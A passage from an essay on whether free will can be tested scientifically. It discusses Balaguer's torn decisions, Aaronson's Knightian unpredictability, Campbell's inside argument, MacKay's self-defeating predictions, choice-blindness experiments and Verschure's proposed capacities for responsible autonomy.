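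The model is also hard to falsify, because even perfect prediction of a saint's behaviour would not refute it. A saint with a σ of 1 always does what she understands to be right, so she is completely predictable and has as much free will as possible.

### Balaguer's torn decisions

Balaguer thinks that no special sign of agency is necessary. He focuses on torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, feels that the options are about equally good, and chooses without resolving the conflict. For example, Ruth might have two job offers that seem equally attractive and just pick one when the deadline arrives.

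The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Balaguer's *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* quotes his view that libertarian freedom comes down to the empirical question of whether some torn decisions are "wholly undetermined at the moment of choice". For Ruth, this would mean that her reasons favored the two jobs about equally and nothing else decided between them before she chose. Balaguer argues that she would then have settled the matter herself, because her own conscious decision settled it. On his account, the right kind of indeterminism gives a person control over a choice, though philosophers often object that indeterminism would make the choice a matter of luck.

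He doesn't claim that such indeterminism exists. *Why There Are No Good Arguments for Determinism* maintains that there is currently no good reason to accept or reject it. In *Free Will, Determinism and Epiphenomenalism*, he argues that science has not ruled out a libertarian free will in which conscious decisions affect what people do.

The weak point is the step from an undetermined decision to Ruth's control over it. Two Ruths could be exactly alike, in identical worlds, until one takes the first job and the other the second. Nothing about either woman beforehand would explain the difference. A critic will call this luck, and Balaguer can answer that the two women simply chose differently. No brain recording could show whether the critic or Balaguer is right. The question is therefore purely empirical only for people who already accept his account of what makes a decision Ruth's own.

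His disagreement with Northcott is smaller than the titles of their works suggest. There was a definite number of fish in the North Sea at noon on 1 January 1900, but nobody will ever find out what it was. Similarly, whether torn decisions are undetermined can be an open factual question even if no feasible experiment will answer it.

### Laws about particular decisions

The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn argues that neuroscientists could threaten Ruth's freedom by establishing a local law, without showing that the whole universe is deterministic. For example, it might be a law that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain, that person decides to press a particular button. If that law were true and the pattern occurred in Ruth's brain outside her control, she could not have chosen otherwise on that occasion.

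Fischborn agrees that existing experiments have not established any such law. Libet recorded brain activity only when a movement followed, so he could not look for exceptions. The patterns that Soon's team found were followed by the "wrong" button about 40% of the time, so they do not determine the choice. But Fischborn suggests that researchers could one day produce a suspected pattern artificially and see whether the decision always followed.

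Eddy Nahmias and Adina Roskies doubted this in published replies. Nahmias pointed out that different brains may produce the same decision in different ways, and that the exact activity behind a complicated decision may never occur twice. A law would then have no recurring pattern to describe. Roskies argued that a group of neurons small enough to obey a simple law would be too small to make a decision, and that the rest of the brain could influence any network large enough to make one.

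Roskies also described a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow and decides to accelerate. Moments later it is too late to stop, but that doesn't mean the driver's decision was unfree. A brain pattern that always leads to a button press might likewise come after the free part of the process. Nahmias added that the best-known arguments against compatibilism start from the distant past, which nobody controls. It is much less obvious that Ruth had no control over her brain activity a few seconds ago, especially if it resulted from her agreeing to take part.

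Fischborn accepted that a few local laws would not refute every libertarian theory, because some libertarians think that only rare, character-forming choices have to be undetermined. He therefore proposed a stronger hypothesis, that every choice follows from some type of earlier brain event that always leads to it. He also replied that his critics' objections supported his main point. Because they had learned from neuroscience how complicated decisions are, he argued, neuroscience must be relevant to whether decisions are determined, in a way that astronomy is not.

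That is a good reply to anyone who thinks neuroscience is the wrong kind of science for the question. It doesn't refute Northcott, who accepts that free will is testable in principle but denies that we can feasibly get decisive evidence.

### Predictability as the testable part

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) doubts that scientists can establish whether Ruth "willed" a decision, because whatever the recordings showed, a sceptic could insist that God or a demon impersonating her had really made it. But he thinks that whether she is "free" is a scientific question, if "free" means that nobody outside her could predict what she will do.

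Ordinary chance does not make something free in Aaronson's sense. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the exact probabilities, and nobody thinks the atom has free will. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. If an engineer replaced the radioactive source with a program that produced similar-looking numbers, it would be odd to say the robot had lost its free will.

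He therefore requires a stronger kind of unpredictability, called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, in which there is no reliable way to work out the probabilities. Almost everyone would put the probability that the last digit of a stock index will be even in three weeks at one half, but there is no comparable agreement on the probability that humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years.

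To test whether Ruth is free in this sense, engineers would try to build a machine that could scan her brain without harming her. Given everything she later saw and heard, the machine would have to calculate the probabilities of her actions as accurately as physicists can for an atom. If it succeeded, she would not be free, even if it could not predict every choice. Random noise in her brain preserves her freedom on Northcott's account, but it would not do so here if the noise followed known probabilities, as an atom's behavior does.

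Aaronson explores the possibility that such a machine could never work because unknowable quantum details, left over from the early universe, affect people's decisions. He is sceptical of this idea, but it has consequences scientists can investigate. The brain would have to amplify tiny quantum events until they affected a decision, and do so fairly quickly. He suggests that ten seconds might be acceptable but a year would not.

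The machine's forecasts would be hard to judge. If Ruth goes running on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning will state the right probability without knowing anything about her brain. The researchers would have to show that no further information could improve the machine's forecasts, which requires proving an absence, as in Northcott's argument about verification. If the machine failed, they might have built it badly. Even if it succeeded, the result would worry only people who think that freedom requires unpredictability, and most compatibilists don't.

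### How much evidence could still do

Northcott's argument against verification holds. None of his opponents offers a feasible way to show that nothing determined a decision in advance, and even if one did, agent causation would still look the same as chance.

His case against falsification is weaker for theories that say which choices are undetermined. If a torn decision is wholly undetermined, nothing recorded beforehand can predict it better than a coin toss. Suppose a fraction *u* of torn decisions are wholly undetermined. A decoder would predict about half of those correctly and, at best, all the others, so its long-run accuracy could not exceed 1 − *u*/2. If it was right 80% of the time, at most 40% of torn decisions could be wholly undetermined, and if it was right 99% of the time, at most 2% could be.

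No experiment has yet provided such a figure, because the existing decoders predicted button presses and simple sums, not torn decisions about things that mattered. Researchers would also have to be sure that the activity they recorded preceded the decision and wasn't part of it. On Balaguer's account, libertarian freedom requires only that *some* torn decisions be undetermined, so no accuracy short of 100% would rule it out. But the theory would lose much of its appeal if the limit on undetermined decisions fell to 2%.

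Suppes responded to the problem by looking for a mark of free will that does not depend on determinism. The example in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* (1994) is a trip to buy milk and bread. No physicist could calculate the route from the shopper's starting position and the laws of physics. But anybody who knows the goal can predict to within a metre where the trip will end, because the shopper keeps adjusting to traffic and other obstacles. In *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models*, Suppes argues that setting goals and finding ways to achieve them are the marks of free will, and that philosophers have made far too much of determinism.

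An experimenter could test for this by closing a road on Ruth's way to the shop and seeing whether she found another route. Her success would not satisfy a libertarian, since a deterministic process could also find a new route. It might not satisfy many compatibilists either. Suppes admits that by his definition even a thermostat shows voluntary motion in a weak sense, because it corrects the temperature towards a goal that somebody has set.

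## The argument that freedom is known only from the inside

Some philosophers think that outside evidence can't reveal freedom, but that the person deciding knows about it because she is the one deciding. On their view, freedom is like effort. Nobody supposes that a thermostat makes an effort when it corrects the temperature, but Ruth does make one when she gets out of bed for a run on a cold morning, and she knows this without seeing a recording of her brain. If these philosophers are right, we should expect every feasible experiment to fail to find free will, and that failure does not count against it.

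### Campbell's argument

*Has the Self “Free Will”?*, a Gifford Lecture by the Scottish philosopher Campbell (1957), is one of the fullest statements of this view. Campbell looks for free will more narrowly than most libertarians do, in the decision whether to make an effort to resist temptation.

Suppose Ruth has promised to visit a friend in hospital but most wants to go for a run. Campbell accepts that her upbringing and temperament, which she didn't choose, affect how strong that desire is. He thinks only the effort to resist it is entirely up to her. When no duty conflicts with what she wants, he grants that her character determines what she does.

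It is therefore hard to refute his theory by predicting people's behaviour. Most of what Ruth does involves no such conflict, so her husband can predict it from her character. Campbell expects rough predictions to work even in cases of temptation, because the greater the effort needed, the less likely people are to make it. A heavy drinker will probably give in to another glass, while a moderate drinker may well refuse it.

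His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An outside observer can perceive only events following other events.
2. Making an effort is an activity, and people can know what activity is only by engaging in it.
3. Somebody deciding whether to resist a temptation can't help believing that the decision is hers alone and could go either way.
4. From outside, a decision that nothing settled in advance would look like a chance event.
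5. So the absence of free decisions from the outside evidence does not show that there are none. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
6. So it is reasonable to trust the experience described in 3, unless there is a strong argument against it.

Step 5 follows from premise 4, because if brain recordings would look the same with or without free will, they aren't evidence for or against it. Premise 4 is also supported by a concession from other libertarians, O'Connor and Clarke, that nobody could observe the difference between agent causation and chance.

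The first two premises support Campbell's conclusion less than he thought. A dentist can't feel a patient's toothache, but a cracked tooth and a wince are good evidence of it. Outside evidence can therefore reveal an experience that only one person has, as long as the experience makes a difference that others can observe.

Premise 3 contains two claims. Campbell supports the claim that the decision could go either way by appealing to the reader's own experience of temptation. To support the claim that the decision is Ruth's alone, he argues that her strongest desire expresses her character as it has developed so far. When she decides whether to oppose that desire, she is deciding whether to oppose her character, and he argues that her character can't determine that decision.

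But Ruth's character includes more than her strongest desire. She may have grown up in a family that took promises seriously, and learned self-discipline from years of training. Her decision to visit the hospital could then result from one part of her character prevailing over another. Campbell replies that the person making the effort experiences herself as acting *against* her character. His reply describes her experience but doesn't show that it is accurate.

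Campbell allowed that the conviction of freedom might be "mere self-delusion", and he devoted much of the lecture to answering objections from outside. But he thought determinists should also examine the experience of deciding and show, if they could, that people can do without the conviction. He thought they paid too little attention to this task.

### Knowing that one is trying

The preceding lecture, *Self-Activity and Its Modes*, argues that people know their own activity directly. Critics had reported that when they looked inward for it, they found only sensations, such as muscle tension, and images. Campbell answered that they were looking among the things they were aware of, while activity belongs to the person who is aware. He thought they would have to relive making an effort, instead of observing it, to find their activity.

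Campbell then considers a man who tries to move his arm, not knowing that it has just become paralysed. The man feels active, but his arm doesn't move. Campbell thinks the man is right that he tried, even though he is wrong about the result. Another person may suspect that he isn't really trying, but his own experience settles whether he is, just as it would settle whether he was in pain.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody is directly aware of the will moving the body. When Ruth moves her leg, her decision works through nerves and muscles that she doesn't notice, so she cannot perceive how it produces the movement. She knows only from past experience that her leg usually moves when she wants it to.

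Campbell concedes this about the leg. He argues, however, that Ruth directly wills only the sensation of moving it, which she has learned to associate with the movement. Someone who has lost a foot but still has sensations of moving it could will those sensations without the movement. In his view, people don't learn from experience that willing tends to produce these sensations, because nobody would try to will something without already believing that it might work.

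Hume's argument still applies to this reply, because the sensation of a moving leg also depends on signals in nerves Ruth is unaware of. And a baby who kicks at random could learn that trying to repeat a sensation often succeeds, just as Campbell thinks babies learn which sensations accompany which movements.

Even so, Campbell's claim about trying is plausible. If he is right, Ruth knows for certain that she is making an effort to go to the hospital, but it doesn't follow that nothing caused her to make it. Someone in pain knows that she is in pain, but she may need a doctor to tell her why. So the comparison with pain supports Campbell on whether people act, but counts against him on whether their acts have earlier causes.

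### From Kant to Libet

Campbell was reworking an old idea. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that nobody can prove freedom theoretically, because everything people observe, including their own behaviour, appears as part of a chain of causes. But he concluded that people must presuppose freedom when they act. Ruth, for example, can't decide about the hospital by waiting to see what the causes will produce. She has to weigh the reasons and act on them, and to do that she has to think of herself as free.

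William James, a founder of American psychology, similarly concluded in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that his own science could not settle whether people have free will. Once Ruth has made an effort, he argued, nobody can tell whether she could have made slightly more or less. To find out, a psychologist would have to measure everything that led up to the effort and show that exactly this amount had to follow, which James thought impossible. He believed in free will, but on ethical grounds.

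The physicist Max Planck thought both sides could be right. In a 1936 lecture, he said the will is causally determined when viewed from outside and free when viewed from inside. He had argued earlier that people can't fully understand the causes of their own present decisions, because each insight into their motives becomes a new motive. If Ruth notices that she is inclined to run only because she is annoyed with her friend, that discovery may change her mind.

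Libet appealed more directly to experience in 1999. He called the nearly universal experience of choosing freely "prima facie evidence" that conscious mental processes can control some brain processes. Prima facie evidence is evidence we should accept unless something outweighs it. He considered determinism and its denial equally unproven, and preferred a theory that fits the experience to one that dismisses it as an illusion.

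But Libet had not always trusted the experience. *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota, 2020) quotes him as writing in 1992 that his results were contrary to people's feeling that they consciously start their voluntary acts. If people are wrong about starting an act, Libet needed to give a reason to trust their experience of controlling it. He also thought evidence could come from sources other than inner experience. He had proposed an experiment to test whether conscious will could influence nerve cells without any neural connection to them, but nobody had carried it out by 1999.

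### A prediction that Ruth cannot accept

Planck's remark suggests that a decision might be settled from one standpoint and open from another. The British brain researcher Donald MacKay tried to prove this by logic, without relying on how choices feel. He published the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960 and summarised it in a talk the same year.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) supposes that a scientist knows everything about Ruth's brain and can calculate what it will do. The scientist writes down a complete description of her brain, including the part that holds her beliefs about the description. That part is still blank because she hasn't read what he wrote. If she reads the description and believes it, that part of her brain changes, and the description is out of date. She would therefore be wrong to believe it, even though it was accurate while he kept it to himself.

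The same problem affects predictions of what she will do. Suppose she is deciding between a run and a coffee, and the scientist correctly calculates that she will go for the run if nobody interferes. If he tells her, the prediction may become wrong, depending on how she responds to predictions.

| How Ruth responds to a prediction | If she reads "run" | If she reads "coffee" | Predictions that stay true when she reads them |
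|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Coffee | Run | None |
| Goes along with it | Run | Coffee | Both |
| Ignores it | Run | Run | "Run" |

If Ruth is contrary, the scientist's prediction will be correct only if he doesn't show it to her. If she goes along with whatever she reads, he can show her a prediction that will come true, but a prediction of "coffee" would have come true as well. MacKay, whose example in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* is a choice between porridge and prunes, says such a prediction is only an invitation to choose.

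He also argues that the scientist can't solve this problem by adjusting the prediction for its own effect, because the adjustment would have an effect too, which would require another adjustment, and so on without end. Fink doubts this in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* and suggests that the scientist might find a prediction that already accounts for its own effect.

For example, suppose Ruth would run 10 km if she read no prediction, but runs 12 − *p*/2 km after reading a prediction of *p* km, because a high number makes her take it easy. If she reads "10", she runs 7. If the scientist allows for this and writes "7", she runs 8.5. If he keeps correcting his prediction this way, she runs 7.75, then 8.125, and the distances approach 8. He could also find this number by solving *p* = 12 − *p*/2, and if Ruth reads "8", she runs 8 km.

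So Fink is right that the regress need not be endless. MacKay himself accepted that a scientist could find a stable description of Ruth's breathing, even if reading it would excite her. But a solution does not always exist, as the contrary Ruth shows. And even when one does, the correct prediction depends on whether she reads it (8 km if she does, 10 km if she doesn't).

MacKay inferred that no such prediction is simply "the truth", since anyone would be right to believe the truth. This inference goes too far. Fink cites a reply by the philosopher John Watkins, who treated the predictions as conditional. The scientist's claim is really that Ruth will run 10 km *if she reads no prediction*. She can believe this without making it false, even after reading it, because it doesn't cover what she does once she has read a prediction.

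The argument does show that Ruth and the scientist have different standpoints on her decision. He can treat it as one more event to calculate, but she cannot use his calculation as a substitute for deciding. The argument does not show that her decision lacks causes. An engineer could build a lamp that turns off when its sensor reads a card marked "on" and turns on when the card is marked "off". Any prediction shown to the lamp on such a card would be wrong, but its wiring would still determine its response.

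MacKay agreed, saying that his argument was compatible with a completely determined brain and that a scientist who kept the predictions secret could predict every choice such a brain made. Takács draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of paradox, arguing that determinism contradicts itself because an omniscient predictor cannot exist. The lamp is a counterexample, because the laws governing it fix its response to each card even though any announced prediction would be wrong.

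MacKay still thought the difference in standpoint was enough for responsibility. A scientist could tell Ruth that she was about to sneeze, and she would sneeze anyway. He could not do the same with her choice of breakfast, because she could prove him wrong. On this account, an act is voluntary if nobody could predict it to the person doing it. MacKay also thought physical chance in the brain would make people feel less in control.

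The lamp can also prove predictions wrong, but it isn't responsible for anything, so this ability can't be enough by itself. Unlike the lamp, Ruth can weigh reasons, which is what compatibilists take freedom to be. Campbell would have asked whether she could have chosen to contradict the scientist with everything else the same, and MacKay's argument leaves that open.

Fink offers a simpler account of why the future looks open to someone making a choice. While Ruth is deciding, she doesn't know what she will decide. If she already knew, we would say she had decided earlier. So she has to treat both the run and the coffee as possible while she weighs them, even if she believes the universe is deterministic. On this account, the openness is a gap in her knowledge that closes when she decides.

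### Whether people can feel that they could have done otherwise

Critics of the inside argument have long suspected that people think their actions are uncaused because they don't know the causes. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza wrote that people think themselves free because they are aware of their actions but ignorant of what causes them. He imagined a stone that became conscious in mid-flight. It would be aware only of its own striving to keep moving, so it would believe that it was flying because it wanted to.

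In 1839 Arthur Schopenhauer described a man who finishes work at six in the evening and reflects that he could go for a walk, visit a friend or run off into the wide world and never return, but is freely choosing to go home to his wife. Schopenhauer compared him to water remarking that it could form high waves or shoot up in a fountain, but was voluntarily staying calm in its pond. The man is right that he could do any of these things *if he wanted to*, but he can't learn from self-awareness whether he could have wanted something else.

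In 1865, John Stuart Mill argued that people can be conscious of what they are doing or feeling, but not of an ability. Ruth learns that she can run 10 km by running that distance or something similar. Likewise, if she believes she could have skipped the hospital visit, she may be remembering times when she broke a promise. Her mood or reasons were different then, so those occasions can't show whether she could have skipped the visit under exactly the same conditions.

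Ota thinks Spinoza's explanation is incomplete. If ignorance of causes were enough to produce a feeling of freedom, headaches should feel free too, since people don't feel their causes either. But people aren't tempted to report that a headache feels uncaused. This is a good objection. A better explanation would have to identify something that happens when people make decisions but not when they have headaches. Considering alternatives is an obvious candidate.

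Ota himself uses the experience of acting as evidence against free will. He holds that when people act, they experience the action as originating in their consciousness. If brain activity they are unaware of triggers the action, that experience is false, so people do not act freely in the way they feel they do. This argument avoids the usual objections to Libet because it does not assume that an action is free only if consciousness starts it.

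The argument depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that unconscious activity triggers people's actions, which Ota accepts for the sake of argument but which research on the readiness potential has made much less certain. The second is that his description of the experience is accurate. He bases it partly on reports from Libet's volunteers, who said that their urges to move came "out of nowhere", but someone who says this about a thought might just as well mean that she had no sense of producing it.

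Ota does, however, expose a difficulty for the inside argument. If Ruth's experience includes the information that nothing outside her consciousness caused her decision, a brain recording could in principle prove the experience wrong. If it includes no information about causes, no recording can refute it, but it also gives her no reason to think that her decision was undetermined. Campbell needs an experience that supports libertarian freedom and that outside evidence can't test, and it is hard to see how any experience could meet both conditions.

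### When people are wrong about their own actions

Psychologists can't check whether Ruth could have chosen differently under exactly the same conditions. But they can check some simpler beliefs that people form from the inside, such as whether they caused an event, why they made a choice and whether they moved at all.

In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested people's beliefs about whether they had caused an event. They suspected that people feel they have willed an action when a matching thought comes to mind just before it and no other cause is obvious. About 50 students each sat opposite a person who was secretly working for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of small objects. Every half-minute or so they stopped, and the student rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to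 happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

The student also heard words through headphones, some of which named objects in the picture. Four times, the researchers' accomplice steered the cursor to a chosen object and stopped there. When the student heard the object's name one or five seconds before the stop, the average rating was a little over 60. When the name came 30 seconds before or one second after, the average was about 45. Thinking of the object just before the stop had made students more inclined to believe they had intended it, even though the accomplice had caused it.

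The timing of a word shifted the students' ratings by perhaps 15 or 20 points, but it did not convince them that they had done something they had nothing to do with. Their hands were on the board throughout, so they may have helped to move it, and a rating near the middle of the scale is a reasonable answer from somebody who isn't sure. The experiment shows that people use clues to judge their own part in an ambiguous shared action, but it doesn't follow that they need clues to know that they are getting out of bed.

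In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested how well people know the reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, people then received the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. In three of the fifteen pairs, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

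People noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. Most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

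This is strong evidence that people can invent reasons without realising it, but it doesn't show that they always do. Someone who really chose a face for its smile might still give a false explanation when handed a different one. The faces were also unfamiliar, and little depended on the choice. Ruth, by contrast, would notice if somebody told her that she had chosen the hospital when she had gone running. The experiment also didn't cast doubt on whether people had made a choice.

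Michel Desmurget and his colleagues produced a more basic error in 2009, in seven people who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated the inferior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move. Ota quotes one who said, "I felt a desire to lick my lips." With a stronger current the same patient said, "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" The patient's mouth had not moved. In other patients, the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, and produced real movements that the patients denied making.

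Only three of the seven patients received the parietal stimulation, and all seven had brain tumours, so nobody knows how typical their experiences were. An electric current is also a crude substitute for the brain's normal activity. But the result is a problem for anyone who thinks that people can't be wrong about their own actions. Campbell could say that these patients, like the paralysed man, were wrong only about the result, but the researchers had apparently produced the wanting as well, and the patients couldn't tell from the inside that it came from an electrode.

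In 2013, Josef Parvizi and his colleagues came closer to studying the effort that interested Campbell. They stimulated part of the cingulate cortex, deep between the two halves of the brain, in two people with epilepsy. Both reported expecting a challenge and feeling determined to overcome it. The study had only two patients, and neither was resisting a temptation. Still, if an outside cause can produce a feeling of determination, having that feeling is poor evidence that there is no outside cause.

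Experiments like these can only partly discredit inside knowledge. Researchers know what Desmurget's patient felt only because the patient told them. Swinburne (2011) argues that believing what other people say requires assuming that their intentions, together with their beliefs, cause them to say it. A researcher who relied on such reports to show that intentions never cause anything would undermine their own evidence. This is a good reason to reject the most sweeping scepticism about conscious control, but it doesn't support the libertarian view, since an intention can cause somebody to speak even if earlier events caused the intention.

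These experiments, like the timing errors that researchers found in Libet's task, show that evidence from the inside can be wrong even on simple matters. They don't show that Ruth is wrong to believe she could have chosen differently, but they make it harder to argue that she must be right because she experienced the choice herself.

### How planning might feel from within

Campbell challenged determinists to show that people can do without the conviction that they are free. A determinist could instead accept that people have this conviction and explain where it comes from. *Dissolving the Question*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that even a perfect proof that free will is impossible would not explain why people feel free and debate whether they are. It calls for a step-by-step description of a mental process that would produce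 both the feeling and the debate.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, bases his answer on simple planning programs. Such a program has a starting point, a goal and a list of actions. It calculates where each action would lead, then where further actions would lead from there, and labels all these places "reachable". It then compares the results and picks the action that best serves its goal.

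Suppose Ruth's brain does something similar. From home, she could put on her running shoes, which would lead to the park and a clear head, or walk to the café, which would lead to a coffee and a chat. To compare these outcomes, her brain has to suppose that she takes each action, although she will take only one. It therefore has to label both as available until it finishes the comparison. Yudkowsky proposes that the feeling that she *could* do either is what this label is like from the inside.

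On this account, "I could go to the café" means that she would get there if she chose to. It can be true even if the state of her brain guarantees that she will choose the run. She goes wrong when she treats the label as a fact about the world and concludes that physics must have left both futures open. The computer scientist John McCarthy had given a similar explanation in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He proposed that a deterministic mechanism makes the choice using a theory in which several actions are possible, and that people can introspect the stage at which the mechanism has identified those actions.

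This fills the gap in Spinoza's explanation. Ruth doesn't feel free to have or not have a headache, because she isn't comparing a headache with an alternative she could bring about by choosing it. This also explains why the feeling of freedom comes and goes. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky says the feeling occurs when a person believes nothing would stop her from taking any of several actions, and is still judging their consequences without knowing which she will take. The feeling should therefore disappear in a prison cell, or when one option is so compelling that she never doubts what she will do.

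The essay also explains how people come to believe, mistakenly, in a self beyond their character. Ruth sees that she could override her wish to run, and that she could ignore her sense of duty too. Since neither compels her, she concludes that something else must make the decision. Yudkowsky replies that several causes can settle a decision together even if none could do so alone. Campbell seems to make this mistake when he argues for sole authorship, because he infers from the fact that Ruth can oppose her strongest desire that her character does not settle whether she will.

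Someone who believes we know freedom from the inside can answer that explaining a belief does not refute it. Scientists can describe how Ruth's eyes and brain produce her belief that there is an apple on the table, and that belief can still be true. Similarly, perhaps her brain labels both actions as available because they really are.

The apple helps explain why Ruth sees it, since light bounces off it into her eyes. But in Yudkowsky's account, undetermined choices play no part in producing the feeling of freedom. If his account is correct, Ruth would have the feeling whether or not she had libertarian free will, so she can't tell from the feeling whether she has it.

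But it is a proposal about how people plan, based on how programs plan, and neither essay reports an experiment that tests it on people. It also doesn't explain why people experience planning at all, since a satnav can compare three routes, presumably without feeling anything. And it may explain a different freedom from the one in dispute. A commenter on *The Ultimate Source* objected that nobody had ever doubted people have freedom in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky could accept that, because he prefers to give the feeling a sensible meaning rather than treat it as a claim about ultimate causes and then call it false.

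### Real, presupposed or only felt

Someone drawn to the inside argument might reach any of three conclusions. One is that libertarian freedom is real and only the person acting can detect it. Another is that people must presuppose freedom whenever they decide, whether or not it is real. A more modest conclusion is that only the *feeling* of freedom is private, while freedom, if there is any, depends on facts that are the same for everybody.

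The arguments do not show that people detect their own libertarian freedom. To detect it, Ruth would have to be aware that nothing determined her decision, and introspection is a poor way to establish that. She can't perceive her neurons, so on this question she has less information than an experimenter with a scanner.

The feeling might still raise the probability of freedom a little. Suppose somebody at first thinks libertarian free will is as likely as not. She is certain that people would feel free if they had it, and 80% confident that they would feel free even without it, because planning would probably produce the feeling anyway. The feeling then multiplies her odds by 1/0.8, which raises her confidence in free will from 50% to about 56%. If she were sure that planning would produce the feeling, her confidence would stay at 50%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Libet's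 prima facie evidence becomes weaker as the planning explanation becomes more convincing.

The case for presupposing freedom is better, but much depends on what people have to presuppose. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, argues that a person can't reject her own agency, because rejecting a belief is something that an agent does. To measure how much she would lose by giving up a belief, he counts how many of her other beliefs follow logically from it. She would lose very little if she learned that the sky wasn't blue. Silver claims that all her beliefs follow from "I direct my thought", so that she would lose them all if she gave it up.

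The calculation confuses what a belief requires with what logically implies it. Ruth may need to direct her thoughts to believe that the sky is blue, but "the sky is blue" doesn't follow logically from "I direct my thought". Silver's main argument doesn't need the calculation, but it shows at most that somebody must be doing the thinking and that this person can compare ideas and reject some of them. A person could do this even if earlier causes determined every comparison. Silver also admits that he can't reconcile free will with physics, and concludes that people have to live with the contradiction.

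Campbell also expected a contradiction. He thought that if determinism turned out to be well supported, people would have to deny in theory what they cannot help believing in practice, and he saw no reason why they should give up the practical belief. But Fink's account avoids the conflict. To deliberate, Ruth has to treat the run and the hospital visit as open *as far as she knows*, and to assume that her deliberation will affect what she does. Determinism contradicts neither assumption. If the hospital visit is already certain, that may be because she is going to think about her friend and decide to go.

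Kant's version of the argument holds in this weaker form. Ruth can't substitute a prediction for her own decision, and MacKay's argument helps explain why. This is a fact about what deciding involves, and it would be true even in a deterministic universe.

The evidence best supports the view that only the feeling is private. Nobody else can have Ruth's experience of making an effort, and her word is usually the best evidence that she is having it. But other people can sometimes correct her about whether she moved, what her reasons were and whether they made a difference. Whether earlier events fixed her choice isn't private either, though neither she nor anyone else knows the answer.

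## Proposals to make free will measurable

Nobody knows how to find out whether earlier events fixed Ruth's choice. Researchers who want to measure free will have mostly defined it in a way that doesn't depend on the answer, or have measured how much control people feel they have. Either way, they may accurately measure something that isn't free will.

### Six capacities and a lost wallet

The psychobiologist Paul Verschure published a detailed proposal in two papers in November 2026. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, he searches the history of the free will debate for the kinds of control that an agent can lack, and arrives at six capacities that he thinks free will requires. All six come in degrees. The companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, contains equations for them and lists results that would count against each.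 Ruvid's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a press release on a Spanish university network's site, illustrates the capacities with the example of a person who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

Suppose that person is Ruth. Verschure would test her by disturbing one part of her decision process at a time and checking whether the internal quantity specified in the theory changes before her behaviour does. He would not rely on what she does with the wallet, because somebody could hand it in without having the capacities. The tester assumes that she has no autonomy unless the results show otherwise.

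Active decoupling is the ability to think beyond what is immediately present. Ruth sees only a wallet, but she can imagine its owner discovering the loss. In Verschure's model, such imagined scenes guide her actions only while she trusts her picture of the world, and surprises reduce that trust faster than successes restore it. A tester would therefore surprise her and see whether control shifted from planning to more automatic responses. If her trust could never fall or never recover, she would lack active decoupling.

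Endogenous drive means that Ruth's own needs and goals move her. She might weigh returning the wallet against arriving late for work. To test this capacity, an experimenter could create a need, such as hunger, and then satisfy it. A drive of her own should come and go with the need. If it followed only the rewards on offer, or continued after she was full, that would be evidence that she lacks this capacity.

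Leeway is the ability to come up with more than one course of action. Ruth could look for the owner, take the wallet to the police or post a notice. Verschure calculates leeway by multiplying breadth by reach. Breadth is how evenly her thinking is spread over the options she has room for, and reach is how widely her brain explores from there. If she has room for four options and considers all four equally, breadth is 1. If she divides her thinking equally between only two of them, breadth is one half. If only one option occurs to her, breadth and leeway are both zero. Verschure expects reach to be greatest when brain activity is between rigid order and disorder, so leeway should fall if brain activity moves too far toward either.

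Normative self-governance allows her to work out what other people expect and to hold back an action that would break a norm. In the model, she acts only if the pull towards an action and the pull against it differ by enough:

|A⁺ − A⁻| ≥ θ + η × min(A⁺, A⁻)

Here A⁺ and A⁻ are the two pulls, and the smaller one measures how conflicted Ruth is. The required difference starts at θ and grows with the conflict at a rate η. In an example where θ is 0.2 and η is 0.5, the cash attracts her with a strength of 0.6 and the thought of the owner puts her off with a strength of 0.4. The difference is 0.2, but she needs 0.4, so she goes on thinking. If the pulls are 0.7 and 0.1, the difference of 0.6 exceeds the required 0.25, and she keeps the money. Her plan must also be coherent and rest on predictions that have proved reliable. A tester would make each condition fail separately and check that she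 held back without forgetting the option.

The pulls combine Ruth's physical needs with her social ones, which include concern for others. She would fail the test as a "psychopath" if she gave almost no weight to other people's needs, and as a "sycophant" if social considerations crowded out everything else.

Diachronic integrity connects a decision with lasting commitments. If Ruth has always been honest, it would be odd for her to pocket the cash and throw the wallet away. Within a single decision, Verschure multiplies three fractions, which measure how far ahead she thinks, how much she narrows her options and how coherent her thinking stays. If she thinks six steps ahead out of a possible eight, halves the breadth of her options and has a coherence of 0.8, her score is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. Someone who considers the same options all night without narrowing them scores zero. Someone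 whose plan breaks down before she reaches the police station also lacks integrity.

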